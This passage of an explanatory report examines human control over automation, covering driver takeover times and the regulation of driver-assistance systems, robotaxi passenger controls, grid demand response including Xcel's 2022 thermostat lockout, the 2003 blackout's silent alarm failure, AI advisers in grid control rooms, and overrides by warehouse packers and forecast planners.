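GM told the newspaper that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving, and that it has validated the system over 800 million miles. Ford said it had refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before launch. It said nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive, and that neither customer feedback nor its research since has shown confusion. It also maintains that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention.

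The studies are old and at least one was small, so they are weak evidence about the cars on sale now. But GM's mileage figure doesn't refute their findings, because distance driven doesn't measure what drivers understand. Ford's figure does address understanding, but a test after one drive can't show how closely people will watch the road after a year. Ford's safety claim depends on drivers paying attention, and neither driver in the 2024 crashes was doing so.

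Better instruction would probably not have prevented those crashes. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and showed that he knew how BlueCruise worked. The NTSB does not consider unfamiliarity a factor in either crash. It argues that experience can mislead drivers, because a driver whose car has handled hundreds of quiet stretches of motorway learns that nothing happens when she looks away.

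Improvements to the automation may strengthen that lesson. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that the current version, 1.4, stays engaged eight times longer than the first. The NTSB cites research by Reagan and others, who found that drivers using one maker's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, engaged in considerably more non-driving activities than drivers using its earlier ones.

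### The open US investigations

NHTSA began examining Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024 and raised the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis is partly meant "to evaluate drivers' ability to respond to scenarios that exceed system limitations", in NHTSA's words as quoted by Teslarati. NHTSA asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which cited four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. The agency does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since.

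A second engineering analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is also a level 2 system despite its name. Land Line reports that NHTSA is looking at nine crashes in poor visibility, such as glare or fog. The system failed to detect that its view had deteriorated and alerted drivers only just before impact, too late for them to take over. Tesla says a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect.

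In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their cars. The investigation covers five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The crashes resemble those involving Ford's BlueCruise, which suggests that Ford's system is not the only one that has trouble with stationary vehicles, although NHTSA has not yet established the causes.

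A new US standard will require emergency braking that works in conditions like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to postpone the compliance deadline.

### How long does it take to resume driving?

Carmakers next want to let drivers look away from the road. Ford plans to offer an "eyes-off" system in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). A driver using such a system no longer has to watch for hazards, but she must take over when the car alerts her.

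A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take over from an automated system. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. The advantage of sound and vibration fits Ford's finding that most drivers overlooked a green light.

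A mean reaction time of 2.7 seconds can still be too long. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h hands over to its driver 150 metres from a stationary lorry. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 80 metres to stop, which leaves 2.1 seconds to react. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds hits the lorry at almost 60 km/h.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are under no pressure. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when nothing urgent was happening. A carmaker therefore can't assume an immediate response to a routine request. Some of the drivers were probably just taking their time, so the longest times don't indicate how slow people would be in an emergency.

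Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take back the controls. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. Measuring only until the driver first moves the wheel misses most of this period.

Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis of 48 articles confirmed that drivers take over less well when they have been doing something else, especially something that places the same demands on them as driving does. They found only weak evidence that having less time made takeovers worse. The extra information researchers tested giving drivers during a takeover made no difference, which suggests that a better display at that point cannot make up for earlier distraction. Most of this research took place in simulators, where people know that something will probably happen, so ordinary drivers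 could well be slower to respond.

### When the law asks for more than a driver can do

Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from traffic while a highly automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to resume control without delay, either when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive properly. Responding to a prompt is a reasonable duty if the prompt comes early enough. Recognizing the circumstances is harder, because someone reading an email may miss what would be obvious to a person watching the road.

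Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not liable for the way it drives. They become responsible again when they take over or when the time allowed for responding to a request to do so runs out, so how well the Act protects them depends on how much time they are given.

The supervising driver at level 2 gets no such period. She has to notice the hazard, realise that the car isn't responding, and act, possibly without any warning. An attentive driver could have done this in San Antonio, where the Honda was visible for 12 seconds. But she has to stay ready to do it for the whole journey, and the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. Carmakers who know this can't rely on her supervision as a safeguard the way engineers rely on a second brake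 circuit.

This doesn't excuse the Philadelphia driver, who chose to drive after drinking and to travel 27 mph above the limit.

### UN Regulations 157 and 171

Two United Nations regulations divide responsibility between the car and the driver. They apply in the European Union and other countries, but not in the United States.

Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

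The car must check that the driver is in her seat, belted and available. To judge whether she is available, it checks for at least two kinds of evidence from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. She may watch a film on the built-in screen, but the car must switch the film off when it asks her to take over.

If the driver doesn't respond to the request, the car has to make it more insistent within four seconds. If she still doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing down with its hazard lights on until it stops. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting this, but may start sooner after a severe fault. If a collision is imminent while the system is driving, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver, who would be least able to help then.

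Ten seconds is well above Zhang's average, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer, and Merat's needed far longer to steer steadily. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop if nobody takes over. But stopping isn't always safe, because a car that halts in its lane on a dark motorway is the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible and must be able to override the system at any time. The car must monitor whether she is engaged, escalate its warnings if she isn't, and stop if she never responds. If she disengages repeatedly or for a long time, the car must keep the system off for the rest of the journey. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do. Later amendments let some systems begin motorway manoeuvres such as lane changes on their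 own, while the driver supervises.

The ban on misleading customers addresses a real problem. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey in which 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their level 2 car as fully self-driving. Owners in the groups at the higher end of that range also reported doing more things other than driving.

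EU law also requires cars to warn distracted drivers, even when they are driving manually. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement.

### What can a passenger control?

Passengers in a driverless car need some control over the journey and a way to end it, but they are not expected to prevent a crash. They may be asleep, blind or unable to drive, and a brake pedal could create a new danger if they used it at the wrong moment.

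Passengers in robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, can change the destination, ask the car to pull over and call a support agent. The car looks for a suitable place before pulling over, so the request doesn't work as an emergency stop. This is sensible on a fast road, where stopping immediately would endanger everyone, but it may take too long if a passenger smells smoke. The display should therefore confirm that the car has received the request and show where it will stop. Otherwise the passenger can't tell whether the car is looking for a place to stop or has failed to register the request.

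Remote help has limits too. In an incident reported in January 2025, a passenger in Arizona filmed his Waymo car circling a car park while he talked to a support agent, who could not immediately stop it. Waymo said the loop delayed him by about five minutes. He had no effective control of the car during that time, even with a working help button and an agent on the line.

Waymo also has staff who advise the car rather than the passenger. If the software can't work out how to pass a blocked lane, it can send a request to a staff member, who guides it without taking over the steering. This works as long as few cars send requests at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark junctions that the answers came late, and some cars stood in the road. A company that relies on remote staff needs enough of them to handle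 such surges, and its cars need a safe way to wait.

Cars without manual controls are now entering commercial service. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals, from parts of eight safety standards, including the one on brakes, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, though it still needs permission from individual states. In October, NHTSA proposed dropping some requirements for manual lighting controls in automated cars, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports. Passengers lose little when manual controls are removed, since they were never meant to use them, but they then depend entirely on the remaining stop and help functions.

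People outside the car sometimes also need control. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way, but if the car is empty, she needs a hotline that somebody answers or a way to move it herself. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, and NHTSA is gathering comments on remote assistance and on how these cars should deal with emergency crews.

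## How much control do households and grid operators need?

A power grid works only if the electricity going into it matches what people are using at every moment. Grid companies used to keep this balance mainly by turning power stations up and down. As they rely more on wind and solar power, they also need to adjust demand, and some do so inside people's homes.

Householders whose heat pumps, car chargers or air conditioners respond to a remote signal want a comfortable room and a charged car in the morning. Control-room operators have to keep the grid stable, so they need to know its current state and how much demand they can remove. These needs can conflict, because each household that overrides the signal leaves operators with a smaller reduction in demand than they expected.

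### How direct load control works

Direct load control lets a grid operator, a supplier or an aggregator adjust household appliances remotely. An aggregator is a company that pools the flexibility of many homes' electricity use and sells it. A grid operator might use direct load control when it expects a shortage between 5 and 7 p.m. on a hot day.

1. **Signal.** The supplier sends a message over the internet to the thermostats of enrolled homes, giving the start, the end and the size of the change.
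2. **Device response.** Each thermostat raises its target from 24 to 26 degrees, or switches the air conditioner off for part of every half-hour. A car charger would slow down or wait.
3. **Comfort limit.** If the room reaches 26 degrees, cooling resumes. The operator then loses some of the reduction even though nobody has touched anything.
4. **Override.** A householder who is too hot presses a button and gets her usual temperature back, if the contract allows it.
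5. **Rebound.** At 7 the rooms are warm, so thousands of air conditioners start at once and run without a break. The supplier can prevent a new peak by releasing the homes in groups.

Some systems heat or cool the home before the event so that it needs less electricity during it. In *Taking Charge*, Fell (2016) followed a British field trial in which heat pumps responded automatically to electricity prices, and found that heating homes in advance could make them too hot.

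### Why simultaneous overrides matter most

Suppose 10,000 homes each offer a reduction of 1 kilowatt (kW), or 10 megawatts (MW) in all. If 20 per cent override the reduction, the other 8,000 homes still provide 8 MW. The operator can easily plan for this by counting on only 8 MW or by enrolling 12,500 homes to get 10 MW.

The plan works well as long as households override for unrelated reasons, such as a visitor or a sick child. If each of 10,000 homes has a 20 per cent chance of overriding, the number of overrides will nearly always fall between 1,900 and 2,100, so the reduction will stay within about 0.1 MW of the forecast.

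In a heatwave, households have the same reason to override at the same time. Suppose the supplier calls ten events in a summer and the override rate still averages 20 per cent.

| Event | Override rate | Reduction | Compared with the planned 8 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine ordinary events | 15% | 8.5 MW | 0.5 MW more |
| One event in a heatwave | 65% | 3.5 MW | 4.5 MW less |

The average reduction is still 8 MW, but the shortfall comes on the day when spare power stations are hardest to find, and an operator who knows only the average would not expect it.

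Rebound can make this worse. Suppose each air conditioner draws 2 kW when running and would normally run half the time, so that switching it off saves 1 kW on average. If 6,500 households override together after an hour, their air conditioners run continuously and draw 13 MW until the rooms cool down, compared with the 10 MW that all 10,000 homes would have drawn without the programme. The surge is smaller on days so hot that the air conditioners would have run almost constantly, but the operator still loses the reduction.

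Automation can also synchronise homes' electricity use when nobody overrides it. *TRUSTnEnergy*, a Swedish study of household trust (Katzeff, Strömberg and Hasselqvist, 2022), quotes an industry developer who worries about heat pumps that follow price forecasts. If too many switch on when the forecast price is low, they create demand that the forecast did not include, which makes the forecast wrong.

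### What households say they would accept

In a 2014 survey experiment, published the following year, Fell and his colleagues asked 2,002 British bill-payers about new electricity tariffs. Each participant saw one of five offers. Four had prices that varied with the time of day, some with automated heating to take advantage of them. The fifth, direct load control, had a flat price of 12 pence a unit instead of the usual 14, in return for letting the supplier switch the heating off and on for short periods. The temperature would change by less than one degree, the thermostat would show what was happening, and householders could override the supplier's control as often as they liked.

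Direct load control was the most popular tariff. Thirty-seven per cent said they would sign up for it and 30 per cent said they would not. For the other tariffs, 25 to 30 per cent said they would sign up and 33 to 43 per cent said they would not. People expected more control over their comfort and routines under direct load control than under any other tariff, although Fell had expected them to feel that it gave them less autonomy.

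This is probably because a high price also restricts people. The variable tariffs charged 30 pence a unit at peak times, so a family that needed heat at six in the evening had to pay that price or go cold. But the experiment cannot show how much the override contributed, because everyone who saw the direct load control offer was promised unlimited overrides. The discount may also have been generous. Fell cites an estimate that this kind of control is worth only £10 to £15 a year per home, whereas 14 per cent off the average gas bill at the time would have been about £105.

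More recent British figures suggest that most people have not yet formed a view. *Unlocking flexibility* (Russon and Wakelin, 2025) reports a survey of 2,095 adults for the MCS Foundation, a charity that promotes low-carbon homes. Seventy-eight per cent had never heard of demand-side response, which means shifting electricity use to suit the grid. After reading about it, 48 per cent said they would be very or fairly likely to join a programme. The most common deterrent, chosen by 29 per cent, was too little financial benefit. Russon and Wakelin also interviewed experts, who did name loss of control as a barrier to automation.

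Grid operators can't plan for summer using answers like these, because stated intentions don't show how many households will override the system during a heatwave or leave the programme after one.

### Limits are more useful than an off switch

*Social License to Automate* (Adams, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to actual use by comparing 26 projects in Australia, Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, most of them trials or demonstrations. UsersTCP (2023), the international research programme behind the study, reports over 6,000 participants. The researchers sorted the projects into six levels of automation, which the table illustrates with a car charger.

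| Level | What the household can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Shift its own use after a notification | Plug the car in at 11 pm |
| 2. Manual automation | Program the device | Set a timer |
| 3. Consent | Agree to each event, or it does not happen | Reply "yes" to a text message |
| 4. Veto | Refuse an event that will otherwise go ahead | Reply "no" |
| 5. Restricted automation | Set limits beforehand and interrupt | Ask for 60 km of range by 7 am |
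| 6. Full automation | Nothing, through the system provided | Find out in the morning |

The older scale by Sheridan and Verplank left out limits that the user had set in advance, but this one includes them at level 5. Adams and colleagues found that participants valued being able to override an event but also wanted to set limits in advance, such as the hours when the system could act or the range within which it had to keep a car's battery charge.

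Such limits also help the operator. If a driver has asked for 60 km of range by 7 am, the charging software can calculate in advance how long it can delay charging. If she has only an override button, the operator doesn't find out what she needs until she presses it. Operators should therefore face fewer unexpected overrides in a heatwave when households can state their limits, although the study did not test this.

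People need to understand the limits they are setting. Katzeff and colleagues describe earlier research in which households allowed the system only a narrow range of temperatures because they feared that a wider range would let the temperature change a lot in a short time. A thermostat that showed the expected temperature over the next few hours might have reassured them, and they could then have offered more flexibility without losing comfort.

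The review of 14 research articles found that households worried about losing money, control, and privacy or security. It also reports that a sense of control matters for acceptance even when people never use the controls. The researchers could recruit only two households with automated heating for interviews, so these findings rest mainly on the literature. In the international projects, participants also hardly used the interfaces at high levels of automation, but they most often said they appreciated being able to see what the automation was doing. In one project, people complained because they did not know what was happening in their own homes.

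Enrolment varied with the offer as well as the level of control. In the Austrian village of Eberstalzell, 250 households, about a quarter of the total, joined a project that rewarded them for using local solar power, and 200 of them took an active part. PeakSmart, in Queensland, had more than 90,000 participants despite its high level of automation. It offers cashback when people buy an air conditioner, so they can sign up while they are already deciding on cooling. Adams and colleagues conclude that the projects offer no simple lesson about which level of control people will accept.

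They also warn that most participants were early adopters, often well-off and interested in technology. A retired couple in a draughty rented flat may respond differently. The follow-up by Diamond, Strömberg and colleagues (2024), in *Social License to Automate 2.0*, therefore focused on inclusion and communities.

### The locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, when temperatures in Colorado were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat showed a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". He had overridden such messages before, but this time he couldn't.

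The energy company Xcel locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. All of them belonged to its AC Rewards programme, which paid $100 for joining and $25 a year. One customer's thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, Colorado, along with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the company's settings.

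Xcel pointed out that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explains that members could override the company's settings except in energy emergencies. Talarico said he'd had no idea he could be locked out.

Both accounts can be true. Overrides had worked for six years, so customers had come to believe they could always override, whatever the programme's conditions.

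The lock makes sense for the operator because it prevents the mass override described above, but it also removes the householder's protection on the day when heat is most dangerous. A healthy adult may find 26 degrees a nuisance, but 31 degrees can harm someone who is old or ill. The on-screen message gave customers transparency but no control, and it came too late for them to make other plans.

Xcel could have kept most of the reduction and still protected people. It could have released any home that passed a certain temperature, exempted customers with medical needs, and shown the emergency rule on the thermostat at the start of each summer. Only a few homes would pass the limit at any one time, so Xcel would lose less of the reduction than if everyone could override. The difference depends on how well the houses keep out the heat.

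### Germany's guaranteed minimum

German law doesn't let households override the grid company when it reduces the power of their devices, but it limits how large the reduction can be. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act covers heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioning and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW from the grid. According to *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen nach §14a EnWG* (2024), a guide by the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg, grid companies have had the right and the duty since January 2024 to reduce the power of newly installed devices, particularly when grid security is at risk.

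In return, the household pays lower grid fees. The grid company can also no longer refuse or delay connecting a heat pump or charger because of a possible local overload, as the consumer advice organisation Verbraucherzentrale (2024) explains. And the device can still always draw at least 4.2 kW, because the law forbids switching it off completely, according to the supplier Ohra Energie.

If 20 cars on a street each charge at 11 kW, together they draw 220 kW. If the grid company limits every charger to 4.2 kW, the total falls to 84 kW. Each car still receives 8.4 kWh in two hours, enough to drive about 50 km, according to Verbraucherzentrale. The grid company knows exactly how much the load will fall, and each driver knows the minimum charge she will have in the morning.

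The dimming applies only to these devices and not to ordinary household demand, according to the grid company Regionetz (2023), so a family can still cook and keep the lights on. The rules also exempt direct electric heaters because, according to the German Energy Agency (dena, 2024), they have no stored heat to draw on and dimming them would make homes much less comfortable. In effect, the regulator protects comfort by choosing which devices can be dimmed, whereas Xcel left it to individual customers to press a button.

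The guarantee covers electrical power, not indoor temperature. A heat pump that produces three units of heat for each unit of electricity can deliver about 12.6 kW of heat from 4.2 kW, which is plenty for many houses. But heat pumps are less efficient in cold weather, so 4.2 kW may not be enough for a large, badly insulated house on a very cold night, and the resident cannot override the limit.

Households can choose between forms of fee reduction, and those with an energy management system can divide the guaranteed power between their devices. For example, a driver who needs her car early could give the charger more power and the heat pump less. However, owners of devices outside the listed categories cannot let the grid operator control them in exchange for lower fees, according to Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025).

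A guaranteed minimum is also easier to accept if the grid company rarely uses dimming. In January 2023 the German government told the Bundestag that the regulator's draft allowed dimming only as a last resort, when there was a specific and acute threat to the local grid. The company would have to prove the threat to the regulator on request. Without such a condition, a company might find it cheaper to dim its customers every evening than to lay a thicker cable.

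The German approach suits local overloads, where a predictable reduction in demand is very useful and slower charging barely inconveniences most drivers. It would suit Colorado's air conditioners less well unless the guarantee included a maximum indoor temperature. Because section 14a is compulsory, the number of devices it covers doesn't indicate whether households like it.

### The operators who didn't know their alarms had failed

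Control-room operators already have most of the authority that householders lack. They can ask power stations for more output, reroute electricity and, in an emergency, cut off whole districts. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had all these powers but did not use them because they did not know anything was wrong.

At about 2.14 that afternoon, the alarm function in FirstEnergy's control system stopped working without notifying the operators. Their screen showed no alarms, which normally meant that there were no faults, so they could not tell that the alarm function had failed.

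The computer that ran the alarms failed at 2.41, and its backup failed at 2.54. Technical staff knew the computers had failed but did not tell the operators that they had lost their alarms. At 3.05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and shut down, and by 3.41 two more lines had shut down. Neighbouring companies telephoned to report trouble, but the operators trusted their own system, which showed none. *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes investigators as saying that the operators "took no action" that might have contained the outage.

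According to IT World Canada, the staff noticed the fault at 3.42, when the lights in their own building flickered. They had worked without alarms for nearly an hour and a half. At 4.05 another important line shut down, and the failures then spread too quickly to stop. About 50 million people in eight US states and Canada lost power. Investigators later estimated that the operators might have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4.05. Operators don't take such a drastic step when their screens show no alarms.

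The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, also missed the danger. An engineer there had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that checks the state of the network so that he could run the program by hand. He then went to lunch and forgot to switch the trigger back on.

The Register (2004) reports that the final investigation of the August 2003 blackout listed the "silent failure" of the alarm function among the direct causes. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, objects to explanations of this kind in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), and traces the causes to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". NERC is right that somebody has to answer for a machine that can fail unnoticed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the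 August 14th Blackout* reports more specifically that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working.

Operators thus need information about the monitoring system as well as the grid. A designer could have the alarm system send itself a test alarm every minute and sound a separate warning if the test does not arrive. Each reading could show the time of its last update and turn grey when it is too old. With such a test, FirstEnergy's operators could have known by about 2.16 that they were working without alarms, 49 minutes before the first of those three lines went out. They could then have telephoned their neighbours and checked the lines by hand.

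### AI recommendations in the control room

Grid companies now want software that reports faults and also recommends what to do about them. There may be hundreds of ways to relieve an overloaded line, such as switching other lines or changing the output of power stations, and an operator has only minutes to compare them.

In 2021, Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE and his colleagues described a competition in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. AI agents ran a simulated grid, and each had to warn a human operator in advance when it had little confidence in its own proposals. The organisers gave every agent a limited budget of the operator's attention, and each warning used some of it, so an agent that raised the alarm constantly would have none left for a real emergency.

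This is a good way to make developers take alarm fatigue seriously. It also gives the operator time, which a driver often lacks when her car suddenly hands back control. But the competition represented the operator as a number in a program, so the results cannot show whether a real person would understand a warning, believe it and find a better remedy before the line failed. AI4REALNET, a European project that began in 2023, is studying how people and AI can work together on electricity grids, railways and air traffic control.

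Companies are introducing AI to less urgent tasks first. In July 2025, California's grid operator was preparing to pilot Genie, a generative AI program for handling the equipment outage reports that its staff had been reading by hand. Staff can catch a mistake in this work more easily than a wrong switching command if they can open the original report with one click. A report the program has left out is harder to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

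For each recommendation, operators should be able to see the proposed action, its expected effect on nearby lines, what will happen if they do nothing and how long they have to decide. The software should also show how old its data are and whether it has handled a similar situation before. This list is inferred from the blackout and the experiments on transparency, not from a trial. The nuclear control-room experiments suggest placing the information on the network diagram beside the line concerned rather than on a separate screen.

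The age of the data should be especially prominent. An AI system that receives no report of a failed line will calculate remedies as if the line were still working, and its reasoning may look sound. Operators can't detect this error by studying the system's explanation. They need a second source, such as an independent measurement or a telephone call from a neighbouring company, and enough practice in running the grid by hand to take the caller seriously when their own screens show nothing wrong.

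## How much control do people need in logistics?

Software now directs much of the work of storing and moving goods. The control people need over it depends on their job. A control-room operator has to redirect vehicles, a planner has to correct forecasts, a packer may need to choose a different box, and anyone on the warehouse floor may need to stop a robot.

### Central and decentralised coordination

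Geisberger and Broy describe two ways of running a network whose members can all communicate in real time, both taken from Weyer and his fellow sociologist Stephan Cramer. Under central coordination, one system collects everybody's data and assigns routes, times and resources to suit the network as a whole. Under decentralised self-coordination, each vehicle or person looks for a good local solution and negotiates with others nearby.

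Weyer (2008) points out in *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme* that central coordination works only if people follow the plan, so the centre has to monitor them closely. Geisberger and Broy list total control among the risks, along with people losing the ability to learn and adapt. A warehouse picker whose headset directs her to every shelf may never learn where anything is, and she can't carry on when the headset fails. People have control in such a system when they can refuse an instruction and the plan changes to take account of their reason. For example, a lorry driver who reports a blocked gate should get a new loading slot instead of the same instruction again.

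Self-coordination gives each participant more control, but nobody controls the combined result. The Altenwerder container terminal in Hamburg had this problem in its early years. In 2005 it ran 53 driverless vehicles between 14 quay cranes and 14 storage blocks. Operators decided how to load a ship, and the software worked out the vehicles' jobs and routes. When four cranes worked close together, the traffic became too dense for vehicles to turn inland after delivering their containers. They continued along the quay to the end of the row and bunched up there, although each was following its rules. Geisberger and Broy say such clusters consist of containers, but in Weyer's account they consist of vehicles.

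The operators solved the problem by marking part of the quay as closed, which forced the vehicles to take another route until programmers could change the software. They used the same command when a vehicle broke down, because the others could not find their own way around it. An emergency stop would have ended the jam but also stopped the loading of the ship. Geisberger and Broy want operators to be able to influence and interrupt every process, and at Altenwerder the ability to influence the traffic was what helped. The terminal later put two people in charge of this work instead of one.

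Combining central and local coordination creates another danger if people can receive orders from both. On 1 July 2002 a cargo plane and a Russian passenger jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that arranges evasive manoeuvres directly between aircraft. The system instructed the Russian crew to climb, while the air traffic controller, who could not see this instruction, told them to descend. American practice was to follow the system, but Russian practice gave priority to the controller. Weyer traces the confusion to these conflicting lines of authority, which the people involved had about 50 seconds to sort out.

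A forklift driver could face a similar conflict if the warehouse system sent her down an aisle while her truck's collision warning signaled her to back out. The company has to decide beforehand which instruction she should follow.

Central control can also cover smaller decisions than it once did. Weyer cites Gene Rochlin, who argued that computer networks, such as the stock systems of large retailers, let a head office control small decisions in every branch, which he called "micromanagement".

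### Packers who choose a bigger box

Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, receive instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. They typically switched to a larger box, which took extra time and used more material.

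Sun and colleagues give two reasons for such departures. Sometimes the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. She might see that an item is fragile and needs padding. In other cases, the instruction is complicated, and the packer can't or doesn't want to follow it exactly. Six items may fit into a small box only if she turns each one a particular way, so a larger box is easier to pack.

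The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and prescribed a larger box for those from the start. Sun and colleagues tested it over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. According to Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), larger boxes may cost more, but the company saves more by avoiding delays. The school puts the possible saving at over $2.6 million a year.

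The algorithm had already changed some of its box recommendations to suit packers, so the lower rate does not mean that they became more obedient. They also gained no new control over the system. The company was able to learn from their past overrides only because it had allowed and recorded them. Packers still rejected the recommended box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, so the override remained necessary even with the better algorithm.

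Predicting an override also doesn't explain why it happens. If a packer wants room for padding, the larger box is the right choice, but if she finds the instructions confusing, a clearer diagram might solve the problem without using more cardboard.

### Planners who change the forecast

Demand planners have more time than packers and more freedom to override the software. Their software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and they can raise or lower the figure.

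*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examines over 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91 per cent of the forecasts their software produced. At a retailer that made more than 26,000 forecasts a week, four planners changed about 8 per cent. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

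At the three companies other than the retailer, these changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or made the forecasts worse. Reductions helped much more than increases, and over a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If the program forecasts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, the error grows from about 3 per cent to 12. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the companies had banned increases and kept reductions, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6.

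They blame optimism, especially about promotions. Planners also tend to find an explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. They are more likely to have a good reason for a large change, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. A fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports the same pattern.

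When the retailer's planners increased a forecast, the average error rose from 32 to 65 per cent. This comparison was unfair to the planners, because they were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which is more than they expected to sell. But both figures were called "forecast", so another manager could easily have mistaken the stock target for expected sales.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured profit instead of accuracy. At a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

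### When does an override add information?

An adjustment makes a forecast more accurate if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed. If demand will be 200 units above the forecast, any increase of less than 400 brings the forecast closer to actual demand. A planner can't know the exact correction beforehand because part of the error is random, but she may know about an event that the forecasting program has no data on.

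Suppose random swings in demand alone give the program a typical error of 50 units (the square root of the average squared error). If the planner has no new information, her adjustment is unrelated to these swings and adds its square to the average squared error. If she knows that a promotion will add 200 units, only the square of the difference between her adjustment and 200 adds to it.

| What the planner knows | Her adjustment | Typical error without it | Typical error with it |
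|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the program doesn't | +10 | 50 | 51 |
| Nothing the program doesn't | +50 | 50 | 71 |
| A promotion will add 200 | +150 | 206 | 71 |
| A promotion will add 200 | +450 | 206 | 255 |

This fits Fildes and Goodwin's findings that small adjustments do little damage but waste time, and that an optimistic planner can lose the benefit of good information by overestimating its effect.

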